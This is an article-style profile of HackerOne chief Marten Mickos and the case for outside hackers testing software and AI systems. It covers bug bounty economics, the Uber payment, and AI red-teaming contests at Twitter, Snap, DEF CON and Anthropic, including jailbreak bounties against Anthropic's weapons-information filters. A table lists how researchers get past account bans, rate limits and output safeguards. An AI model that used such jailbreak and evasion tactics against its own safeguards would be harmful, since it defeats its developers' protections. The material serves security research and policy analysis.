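# Marten Mickos on hacker-led testing of AI systems and bug bounties

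## From MySQL to HackerOne: the case for outside hackers before generative AI, 2001–2022

Marten Mickos is a Finnish technology executive, born in 1962, who ran the security company HackerOne from November 2015 to November 2024. HackerOne connects organizations with outsiders who look for security flaws in their systems and earn money for what they find. In 2023 and 2024 Mickos argued that these outsiders should test AI systems as they already tested other software, and that AI would make them more productive without replacing them. He had already argued for years that outsiders should test websites, apps and military networks, always as the head of a company that sold this service.

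A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker could exploit. Ethical hackers, also called white-hat hackers or security researchers, look for vulnerabilities in order to report them. Mickos and HackerOne use the phrase "hacker-powered security" for testing done wholly or partly by independent outsiders.

### Career

Mickos earned a master's degree in technical physics in Helsinki and became chief executive of MySQL AB in January 2001. The company built a commercial business on its open-source database, MySQL, whose code anyone could read, copy and change. Sun Microsystems bought MySQL AB for $1 billion in 2008, and Mickos left Sun the following year. From 2010 he ran Eucalyptus Systems, a maker of open-source cloud software, until Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2014 and put him in charge of its cloud business. Security got little attention in the MySQL years. "I couldn't spell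 the word security," he said in The Secure Developer's *Collaborative Security With Marten Mickos*, a podcast interview from about 2018, and he blamed people like himself for the insecure software now in use.

A group of Dutch hackers had founded HackerOne three years before Mickos arrived. Darrow (2015), in *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne*, reported that the company had raised about $34 million and had customers such as Airbnb and Twitter. It then had 50 employees and $0.5 million in sales. By the summer of 2023 it had 450 employees and reportedly around $100 million in sales, according to Dallaway (2023), in *Getting to know*. HackerOne (2024) appointed Kara Sprague, previously chief product officer at the software company F5, to succeed him on November 4, 2024, and kept him on as an adviser. Since 2025 he has worked at Aalto University in Finland, where he is building a school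 for company founders.

### How a disclosure program and a bug bounty work

A vulnerability disclosure program gives outsiders a published channel and rules for reporting vulnerabilities to a system's owner. In *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mickos (2018) compared such a program to a neighborhood watch. If the owner pays for valid reports, the program is a bug bounty. Bug bounties are older than the web. In 1983, the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system.

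The owner first sets the scope, meaning which systems hackers may test and what they must leave alone. Uber, for example, posted a "treasure map" that pointed hackers to the systems it cared about most. Rules usually forbid copying data out of the system, though Mickos conceded to senators that a hacker sometimes has to open a file to learn whether it is sensitive. Nearly all HackerOne programs cover live systems, because those are what criminals attack. An exception is Panasonic Avionics, which makes in-flight entertainment systems and has hackers test its product on a device on the ground. New customers typically begin with invited hackers and open the program to everyone later.

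A hacker who finds a possible flaw submits a report through the platform. The company, or a vendor it pays, then triages incoming reports, deciding which are valid, new and serious. Triage causes disputes because a hacker who reports a flaw the company already knows about may get nothing. Valid reports go to the company's engineers, who repair the flaw and mark it as fixed. In the best case, Mickos told The Secure Developer, they also ask why the same kind of flaw keeps appearing and change how they write code.

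Payment depends on severity, and the customer decides the amount. In early 2018 the average bounty was about $500 and the highest on offer was $250,000. Hackers must supply identifying information and tax forms before they can collect. In 2015 HackerOne gave its software away and took 20% of each bounty, so it earned more when its customers paid out more. Mickos contrasted bounties, which pay hackers only if they find something, with penetration tests, in which a hired team examines a system for a fixed fee. He wrote that the buyer of a penetration test pays for effort and often wants a clean report more than a complete one.

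### The "immune system" and its arithmetic

Mickos set out the fullest version of his case at the Senate hearing on February 6, 2018, which was prompted by a data breach at Uber. He asked for changes in the law and called hackers the internet's "immune system", an image he credited to a TED talk by the security researcher Keren Elazari. He argued that ethical hackers approach a system from the outside, as criminals do, and without the assumptions of the people who built it. Customers often worried that a bounty would invite criminals in. Mickos answered that criminals attack without an invitation, so a program only adds friendly hackers to the hostile ones already at work. He had already criticized the alternatives in a 2016 keynote, where eWEEK reported him saying that the world was spending $80 billion a year on security products that did not protect it.

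In the testimony, Mickos argued that more attempts make it more likely that someone will find each flaw, and that over time the result "improves asymptotically towards 100%".

Suppose each hacker independently has the same chance p of finding a particular flaw. One hacker misses it with probability 1 − p, and n hackers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, that is 63% for 100 hackers and 99% for 500. On these assumptions, Mickos is right that the chance of finding the flaw climbs toward 100% as more hackers look for it.

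The chance of finding an obscure flaw rises slowly as more hackers join, though, and Mickos said that the unpredictable flaws matter most. If only one hacker in a thousand would spot a flaw, 500 hackers have a 39% chance of finding it, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600 hackers. Finding every flaw is harder than finding any one of them, and an attacker may need only one that was missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each of 500 hackers has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, the chance that they find all 100 is only about 52%.

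Independence is the weaker assumption. Hackers learn from the same published reports, use the same tools and look for the kinds of flaw that pay. If 500 hackers fall into 20 groups whose members would all spot or miss the same things, the crowd is only as effective as 20 independent hackers, and the chance that someone finds the flaw drops from 99% to 18%. For a flaw that nobody in the crowd has the skill to see, p is zero and extra people add nothing. Mickos's answer was diversity. HackerOne kept skill profiles of its hackers so that it could match them to each customer's technology. As an example of what an unusual mind can do, he cited a hacker in the Army's program who combined two flaws, neither interesting alone, to get from a public recruiting website into an internal Defense Department network. He argued that a scanner could not have made that connection.

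The formula also fails when a program excludes some systems or when code changes. Criminals don't avoid the excluded systems that ethical hackers leave alone. Mickos compared a bounty program to microwave popcorn, with a burst of reports followed by fewer and fewer, but he added that each software release brings more flaws. When reports slowed, he recommended raising the bounties repeatedly to keep hackers interested. This is sensible, but it makes n depend on the customer's budget.

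Mickos went further in his testimony and said that this one practice "covers every possible cause of cyber breach". Senator Richard Blumenthal cited an estimate by the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group, that 93% of breaches in 2017 came from poor security practice rather than software vulnerabilities. The estimate probably overstates the share of breaches that outside hackers would miss, since it counted failure to update software as poor practice and they can often spot an outdated server. But a bug bounty does not teach employees to recognize a fraudulent email. Mickos took a more careful and much more defensible position in his written answers, which are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019), the full record of the hearing. He recommended several layers of security, starting with design and quality assurance, with outside hackers as one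 layer.

### The military programs

Mickos's best evidence came from the US Department of Defense, which ran a series of short bounty programs on HackerOne.

| Program | Dates | Participants | Valid flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon | April 18 – May 12, 2016 | more than 250 | 138 |
| Hack the Army | November 30 – December 21, 2016 | 371 | 118 |
| Hack the Air Force | May 30 – June 23, 2017 | nearly 300 | 207 |
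| Hack the Air Force 2.0 | from December 9, 2017 | 27 | 106 |

Hack the Pentagon cost $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per valid flaw. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, said that a conventional outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. Nobody ran such an audit for comparison, so the saving rests on Carter's estimate, but the bounty would still look cheap even if that estimate were far too high. Reports also came quickly, and the Army received its first within five minutes of launch.

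Triage also took work in the Army program. Hackers filed 416 reports, of which 118 were unique, valid and actionable, so staff had to read and then reject or merge about seven in ten. In the first Air Force program, a little over 50 of the nearly 300 people who registered earned a bounty.

These figures can't establish a detection rate, because nobody knew how many flaws there were to begin with. The second Air Force round found another 106 about six months after the first, either because the first crowd had missed them or because they were in newer or different systems.

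Senator Jerry Moran asked Mickos for numbers comparing his model with scanners and penetration tests. Mickos replied that HackerOne's customers had resolved more than 65,000 vulnerabilities, and that bounties kept finding flaws after the other methods had finished. This is decent evidence that outside hackers find flaws the other methods miss, but it doesn't show that they do better, because a scanner or a hired team might also find flaws after a bounty had stopped producing reports.

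### How large is the crowd, and who fixes the bugs?

In his testimony, Mickos said HackerOne had over 160,000 registered hackers and expected more than a million within years. Those totals greatly overstate the number of active hackers. By February 2020 HackerOne was claiming more than 600,000, but a press investigation from that year, reposted on dotat.at, reported that 9,650 users had submitted valid bounty reports in 2019. That is 1.6% of the accounts. The reporter had two accounts, one of them forgotten. Mickos had partly acknowledged the problem when the total stood at 200,000, telling The Secure Developer that not all of them would hack and that some accounts might be fake.

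Even fewer researchers look at any one company. More than 500 took part in Uber's program over nearly three years and helped resolve over 800 vulnerabilities, a useful result for about $1.3 million in bounties. Even at a famous company that paid well, the number of participants was roughly the n = 500 used in the calculation above, and they did not all examine the same code.

By 2020 people openly disputed the value of the whole bug bounty model. That March, David Z. Morris investigated it for Fortune under a headline asking whether bug bounties were "Security Botox" or "amazingly successful". *Bug bounty botox*, a 2019 LocoMocoSec conference talk, had already used the Botox comparison, and its abstract likened the platforms to phone companies that boast of speeds their customers never get.

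Katie Moussouris, the most persistent critic, was not against bounties and had created Microsoft's first ones. She had also advised the Pentagon before its program. She now ran Luta Security, which sells advice on handling vulnerability reports, so she had a commercial interest too. At the 2018 hearing she argued that the market was producing more people to find bugs but not more to fix them. In *Statement of Katie Moussouris* (2018) she warned that if bounties rise too far, developers will find it more lucrative to hunt for flaws than to write sound code or repair it. Asked about small businesses, she told the senators that organizations should run freely available tools on their own systems before asking strangers to look. Mickos, answering the same question, recommended a disclosure program for anybody.

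The point about tools is the most damaging. In *Relying on bug bounties 'not appropriate risk management'*, Moussouris described a researcher who earned $119,000 in four hours by reporting simple bugs of a known type. The researcher did well, but the organization could have found the bugs for far less money. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reported her saying at a 2022 security conference, four years after the hearing, that bounties "have not delivered on their great promise".

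Customers sometimes asked Mickos why they should look for more flaws when they already had a hundred they could not fix. He called the question sad but valid. He said such a company should limit its program to the most severe flaws, and that a company that cannot fix its software at all has a bigger problem, which it must solve anyway by hiring engineers or retiring the code. This is good advice, but in giving it Mickos conceded most of Moussouris's point that a bounty improves security only where the owner has people to act on the reports.

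### Uber's $100,000 payment

In the autumn of 2016, two people got into a private Uber source code repository, found an access key there, and used it to download a backup with data on about 57 million riders and drivers. On November 14, one of them emailed Uber anonymously and demanded a six-figure sum. That December, Uber paid $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which had a published maximum of $10,000, in exchange for a promise to delete the data. It did not tell the public about the breach until November 2017.

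The case was awkward for Mickos, who testified that bounty platforms "offer no benefit to someone with criminal intent" because criminals would have to identify themselves and could be paid only for following the rules. The two data thieves had collected ten times the published maximum. Uber did later say that making the payment had helped it learn who the intruders were, which supported his point about identification. Moussouris asked, in effect, why anyone would stop at finding a bug for $10,000 if a breach paid $100,000.

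Mickos said that he could not discuss much of the incident because of legal proceedings. "We do not engage in extortion payouts," he told Blumenthal. He said that HackerOne does not normally see the contents of a report, and that the customer reads it, judges it valid and tells HackerOne what to pay. Senator Brian Schatz then asked in writing whether Uber had broken HackerOne's code of conduct. Mickos answered that it had not, and that HackerOne had neither suspended nor penalized the account. But John Flynn, Uber's security chief, had told the same hearing that the intruders made extortion demands and that a bounty program was the wrong way to deal with them. Mickos's answers are hard to reconcile with Flynn's testimony unless HackerOne relies on customers to report extortion to enforce its ban on extortion payouts.

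### What he took from open source

Secrecy caused much of the damage at Uber, and Mickos disliked it more than anything else about the security industry. He traced this view to his years in open source. In *Marten Mickos: Why I Joined HackerOne as CEO* he quoted the programmer Eric S. Raymond's maxim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and presented HackerOne as applying the same principle in a new industry. The probability argument he gave the Senate is a numerical version of Raymond's maxim and has the same weakness, because additional people help less if they all look in the same place.

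HackerOne began offering its service free to open-source projects in 2017. Cash rewards would come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a nonprofit that collects donations from wealthy companies, but Mickos told Fortune (2017) that projects would often not need them, because many hackers test open-source software without pay. About a year later, he told The Secure Developer that the shortage was of maintainers with the discipline to repair old code when writing new code is more fun. He did not consider money or hackers the real bottleneck. Moussouris had said much the same about companies.

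Mickos had once thought that if an owner ignored a report, the finder should keep quiet, but by 2018 he believed that publishing the flaw served society. He pointed to Google's Project Zero, a research team that publishes flaws when owners fail to act. He also wanted software companies to copy airlines, which share safety information with competitors and do not punish honest mistakes. HackerOne adopted "default to disclosure" as a company value, but disclosure on its site was incomplete in at least one case. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union pointed out at the hearing that Uber's HackerOne page still listed its top bounties as between $4,400 and $20,000 and did not mention the $100,000.

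In the Linux Foundation's *Mårten Mickos on How Open Source Has Changed Our World*, Mickos argued that open source is much more secure per line of code than closed source, because everyone learns of its flaws, while owners of closed code keep theirs secret and unfixed. The comparison is hard to test because outsiders cannot count secret flaws. He also said that a public flaw can wait a long time for a maintainer. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the argument applies to open AI models.

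## The case for hackers testing AI systems, 2023–2024, and how it has held up

AI red teaming means probing an AI system for security flaws, harmful output, bias or other unintended behavior. HackerOne divides it into security testing and safety testing. Security testers check whether an attacker can misuse the system, for example to read another customer's data. Safety testers check whether the system produces harmful or biased output, even when nobody is attacking it. Almost everyone would call a leaked customer record a flaw, but people disagree far more about which pictures are harmful. Most of the trouble with paying hackers to test AI comes from that disagreement.

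### What Mickos argued

Mickos made his fullest statement on testing AI in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge in Cybersecurity*, a chief executive's letter on HackerOne's website. The letter is undated, but he probably wrote it in October 2023 or soon after, because in it he celebrated $300 million in payments to hackers, a total that HackerOne (2023) announced on October 26, 2023.

He quoted Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, who had told the DEF CON hacker convention that summer, "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks." Mickos's own, more practical reasons were that tools such as GitHub's Copilot were producing source code at a rapidly growing rate, which left more to test, and that skilled testers were scarce. He said vetted outsiders solved the shortage. He recommended starting with advice on secure design, auditing the source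 code during development, and running a penetration test and AI red teaming at deployment and regularly afterward, along with a continuous bug bounty. HackerOne sold all of these services. The order is still sensible, because a one-time test goes out of date whenever the owner changes the model.

Mickos's statistics did little to support his argument. He wrote that 70% of customers credited hackers with averting a significant incident and that 61% of hackers planned to use and develop hacking tools with generative AI. Both figures come from surveys in HackerOne's *2023 Hacker-Powered Security Report*. Neither measures how well hackers test AI systems, and customers may be wrong about whether hackers averted an incident.

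Mickos returned to the subject a year later in Slice of Technology's *#20* (2024), a podcast episode made with the HumanX conference and released on November 2. According to HumanX's written summary, Mickos accepted that "evil empires" might misuse AI but thought the greatest risks often came from an organization's own oversights, including inadequate internal testing. His 90-day plan for companies bringing AI into their security work began with red teaming the AI tools they already had. He also told them to keep their established security practices. If oversights are the main danger, though, better internal testing is the obvious first remedy, and Moussouris had told the Senate much the same about ordinary software.

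Mickos wrote and spoke about security flaws, bias, unacceptable images and hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact), treating AI as software with some new kinds of bug. Neither the letter nor the HumanX summary mentions loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. Mickos also did not discuss systems that behave well only while someone is testing them.

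### The two tests he cited

In the letter, Mickos described two AI red teaming exercises without naming the customers. The first, which he dated to "two years ago", was a search for algorithmic bias at a leading social media platform. This was almost certainly the bias bounty that Twitter (2021) ran through HackerOne from July 30 to August 6, 2021.

Twitter had used an algorithm to crop photos in users' timelines. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, noticed that it favored his white face over a Black colleague's. Twitter's researchers investigated for four months and confirmed that it tended to favor white people over Black people and women over men. The company then published the code and invited anyone to look for further harms. Staff received about 32 entries, most of them in the final hours, and had less than 48 hours to grade them, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*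 (2021). An earlier Tech Brew report (2021) listed five prizes totaling $7,000.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the algorithm favored young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and that it preferred English text to Arabic script. Twitter's own study had focused on race and gender, so for $7,000 in prizes the company learned about several biases that its staff had not reported. Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) concluded that "we can't solve these challenges alone". The contest is good evidence for Mickos's claim that outsiders notice what insiders miss, but weaker evidence for paying them, since Madland and other users had exposed the original problem without pay. Twitter had also partly retired the algorithm before the contest began.

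The other exercise, which was under way when Mickos wrote, tested whether a text-to-image system would produce unacceptable content. The customer was probably Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap's staff chose eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence and self-harm, and wrote precise descriptions, called "flags", of forbidden pictures. Each flag carried a bounty. HackerOne vetted the testers, excluded anyone under 18 and asked candidates how well they could tolerate disturbing images.

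The first round had more than 100 flags. For the second, Snap kept only ten, which it expected to be much harder, and raised the bounty. Four of the 21 researchers captured at least one. Snap and HackerOne have not published what the exercise cost. The figure of more than $1 million on HackerOne's customer page covers a partnership of over ten years.

Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, was surprised that many of the researchers got around the filters through creativity and persistence despite knowing little about AI. Mickos's case depends on existing hackers being able to test AI usefully without years of retraining, as some did at Snap.

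### Larger crowds at DEF CON and Anthropic

At DEF CON in August 2023, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and its partners SeedAI and AI Village let the public test eight language models. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They could choose among 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to invent a law. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. The three winners each received a graphics processor worth $4,500.

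According to ITPro Today's summary of the results, the chatbots were fairly hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to push into inaccuracies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprinted the organizers' main conclusions, including that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use and that innocent users could accidentally lead a model into a false or biased answer. For this kind of failure, a company may learn as much from people who use the product normally as from hackers, whom Mickos had presented as people who think like criminals. The organizers could not fairly rank the models, because some had little safety training and others came with extra layers of protection.

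Testers were also spread unevenly across the challenges. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while a challenge about inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191. Large numbers of testers do not help much with a question that few of them choose to work on. Snap had dealt with this by removing flags once someone captured them and adjusting the bounties on the rest. The DEF CON organizers moved away from one-off prompts in 2024, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. According to a winner's account that CSET also published, a panel of judges evaluated the flaws that competitors reported.

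Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its testers a much narrower task. It had built filters to stop jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) from drawing out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither Mickos's letter nor the HumanX summary mentions this danger. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty program, supported by HackerOne, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

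From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic ran an online demonstration of its filters in which people tried to get past them on eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour worked by all participants.

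If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it would have reported no successes. The two totals show that a few thousand hours without a success can prove little, though they are not a fair comparison of the filters because the tests had different questions and rules. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether they had succeeded. In its next program with HackerOne, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version.

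### Where AI flaws do not fit a bug bounty

Between January and late February 2024, more than 200 hackers submitted over 1,200 reports of safety and security flaws in AI systems and earned more than $230,000 in total, according to HackerOne (2024). That is about $190 per report. Deciding which reports deserve payment is a harder problem for companies than finding hackers willing to do the work.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that mentioned AI risks, it counted how often each kind of flaw was eligible.

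| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that redirect a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Mickos's advice to test AI like other software works best for the parts of AI that resemble other software. Companies mostly accept AI flaws that are similar to ordinary software flaws and often turn away the rest. The size of the rewards does not seem to be the obstacle. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

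Some vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded flaws that nobody could reliably reproduce. Dane Sherrets, a solutions architect at HackerOne, said it was "impossible" to rely on traditional triage, in which staff recreate the problem, because a generative model gives a different answer each time. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because staff can run the same input repeatedly and measure how often it fails. If an input produces harmful output in 5% of runs, one attempt to reproduce it will usually fail, but 60 attempts have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Mickos's argument for large crowds uses the same calculation. The system's owner must still decide what failure rate is acceptable. A rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million uses.

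Someone also has to write down what counts as harm before anyone can judge a report. Kyra Yee, a Twitter research engineer, told Tech Brew that ordinary bounties are "pretty black-and-white", whereas people define fairness differently. Twitter's scoring rules gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this would discourage research on harms to small groups, such as trans people. Twitter's staff and judges also disagreed about the entries, and the company added "honorable mentions" at the last minute for findings its rules had undervalued. Snap avoided most of these arguments by describing each forbidden image in advance, but it gave up part of what Mickos valued in outsiders because the testers were looking for harms Snap had already imagined.

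Duplicates are also harder to define. Two software bug reports are usually duplicates if one repair fixes both. With a language model, two differently worded inputs may exploit the same weakness or separate ones, and often nobody can tell which. When several people captured the same flag, Snap paid the bounty for the most realistic image and gave bonuses for other useful data. That is workable with 21 testers, but other contests are much larger. In a 2025 contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times. The contest covered 44 harmful behaviors and 22 models, an average of at least 64 successes per combination. A company could use those results as test data, but it could not sensibly triage them as 62,000 separate bugs.

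The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 reporting systems, including Anthropic's on HackerOne, and consulted 49 experts, two of them from HackerOne. A researcher who finds a shared flaw often has to report it separately to each developer, on forms with seven to 53 fields. Most forms lack a standard field for details that would speed up a repair, such as the model's version and how the researcher accessed it. Longpre and colleagues concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software reporting. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, which Mickos had wanted software companies to do when he told them to copy the airlines. They propose a single form that can send one report to many recipients. Several organizations have agreed to receive these reports, but Longpre and colleagues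 have not yet measured whether the form leads to faster repairs.

Fixing flaws is the most serious difficulty. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and check that the flaw is gone, but retraining a model may stop one harmful answer while leaving close variants, or change unrelated behavior. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and note that OpenAI excludes some issues that "cannot be fixed directly".

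Companies can still use the reports. Anthropic can update its filters against new attacks, and Snap added the prompts from its exercise to a safety benchmark. But Moussouris's old complaint, that bounties produce finders faster than fixers, is harder to answer for AI. Mickos could tell a company with too many software bugs to hire engineers, but nobody knows how to fully fix some AI flaws. Outsiders also often can't check what happened to their reports. Tech Policy Press criticized a public OpenAI red-teaming challenge for this, and asked for more transparency about how the company acts on findings.

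### People and automated testing

HackerOne's officers have made both modest and ambitious claims for human testers. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Sherrets called outside researchers "an essential complement" to internal teams. The Twitter and Anthropic results support that claim. He had gone further after the Snap exercise, describing a creative, exhaustive human approach as the most effective way to combat harm.

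The research is mixed on that larger claim. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. People solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used automation, alone or with manual work, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand. Only about one user in 20 automated anything. The researchers work for Dreadnode, an AI red-teaming company, and did not randomly assign people to methods. Users who can write a script may be better or more persistent testers, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. On some creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand were faster than those who succeeded with automation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and judged that people were still the most effective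 source of tailored attacks, though expensive at scale.

Both papers predate the much more capable models of 2026, so neither can show that people still have an advantage. Arbisser expected any such advantage to be temporary in each area. She told HackerOne that companies would rely more on automation and existing datasets as a type of test became familiar, but would need human ingenuity to understand problems in new areas. This is a more convincing case for outside hackers than a general claim that people test better than machines. Organizers still recruited people in 2026, when more than 80 experts tested AI applications for data leaks in a Singapore challenge described by IMDA (2026), the government's media and technology regulator.

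## Legal protection and government policy for people who test AI, 2018–2026

Unlike the testers at Snap and Anthropic, people who probe a public chatbot on their own initiative often lack permission. In the United States, a prosecutor or the chatbot's company may be able to use two federal laws and a contract against them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets some victims sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. AI companies' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and users who break them can lose their accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the example of Reid Southen, who was investigating "visual plagiarism" by the image generator Midjourney.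 Midjourney banned him, so he opened two more accounts to finish the work. It banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow stated conditions. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes the usual company version as a statement that such researchers "will not be subject to legal action from that organization". This statement therefore binds the company that makes it, but not prosecutors or other companies. It can still help in a criminal case. The main offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is access without authorization, and GitHub, for example, declares research within its bounty rules to be "authorized" under that act.

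### What Mickos asked the Senate for

In the 2018 testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Mickos asked senators to support changes to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that would remove criminal penalties for "actions that do no harm to consumers". He also wanted a single national breach-notification law to replace a patchwork of mostly state laws, and he wanted it to define a breach clearly enough to protect people who run or join a good-faith disclosure program. Finally, he wanted Congress to encourage every company to accept vulnerability reports from outsiders.

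Harm to consumers is a poor test for a criminal law, because a spy who copies one manufacturer's designs for another may harm no consumer. Mickos's next sentence gave a better standard, that people who act in good faith to find and report vulnerabilities should not be "legally exposed". When Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and technology chief, reported the recommendations in *U.S. Senate Hearing*, he included more resources for consumer protection agencies, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission. Mickos had not requested those resources in his written testimony.

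The Supreme Court and the Justice Department gave hackers some of the relief Mickos wanted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that people who already have access to information on a computer do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would decline to prosecute good-faith security research under the act. This was close to what Mickos had asked for, but the policy only guides federal charging decisions. Companies can still sue, states can still prosecute under their own laws, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

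Progress on his other requests is harder to measure. In 2026 HackerOne was still warning customers that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable breach. Reporting channels seem to have become more common. Moussouris told the 2018 hearing that 94% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies had no published channel in 2015. A decade later, Piao and colleagues found none at 36% of AI vendors. The two groups of companies are very different, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

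### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, which set out the terms in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red teaming for major releases, drawing on independent experts. The tests would cover bias, cyberattacks, help with making weapons and a model's capacity to copy itself. The last two go well beyond the flaws Mickos discussed.

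The companies also promised to offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviors, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. They did not promise not to sue or ban testers. The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

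In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. On the promise to reward outside reports, the average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The average makes the companies look worse than they were, because Wang and colleagues gave one point for bounties, contests or prizes and another for including AI in an existing bug bounty, while the companies had promised only one or the other. The average equals 11 of 32 possible points, so three companies must have earned both points and five must have earned one. By the wording of the promise, half the companies had publicly kept it. That is still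 a poor result, because a company that wants reports has every reason to advertise a bounty.

Mickos does not appear to have commented publicly on the commitments. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, did the company's lobbying on AI and signed its filings to the American and British governments. Mickos was still chief executive when she made the earliest filings, but the wording and detailed positions are the company's.

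### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers won one in 2015. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. In its *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023), dated December 21, HackerOne supported the petition but asked for the exemption to cover discrimination and other harmful outputs as well. It also asked the Office to explain how far the existing security exemption protected AI research.

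Researchers who tested AI for bias could not be sure that the security exemption covered them, because a biased system need not have a security flaw. HackerOne gave the example of AI that worsens racial discrimination in housing or financial decisions.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of AI safety research. A coalition of copyright owners, an app developers' association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition. They said the exemption was too broad and might reach disc players that contained AI. They also argued that its supporters had not identified any digital lock they needed to break, that the real obstacle was terms of service, which the Office cannot change, and that lawmakers should settle AI policy first.

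Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, called the research valuable and probably noninfringing. But after reviewing the barriers that researchers described, she did not think section 1201 was preventing the research, so she recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed her recommendation in October 2024.

| Barrier | How researchers get around it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
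|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Open a new account or use a colleague's | Most district courts hold that entering valid credentials is not circumvention |
| Limit on the rate of requests | Space requests out or switch internet addresses | Spacing requests out resembles compliance, and the limit does not effectively control access |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Write a jailbreak prompt | The prompt enters the system like any other, and a near-infinite variety of prompts pass the filters |

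The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office in these proceedings, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It thought that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions would be breaking a digital lock.

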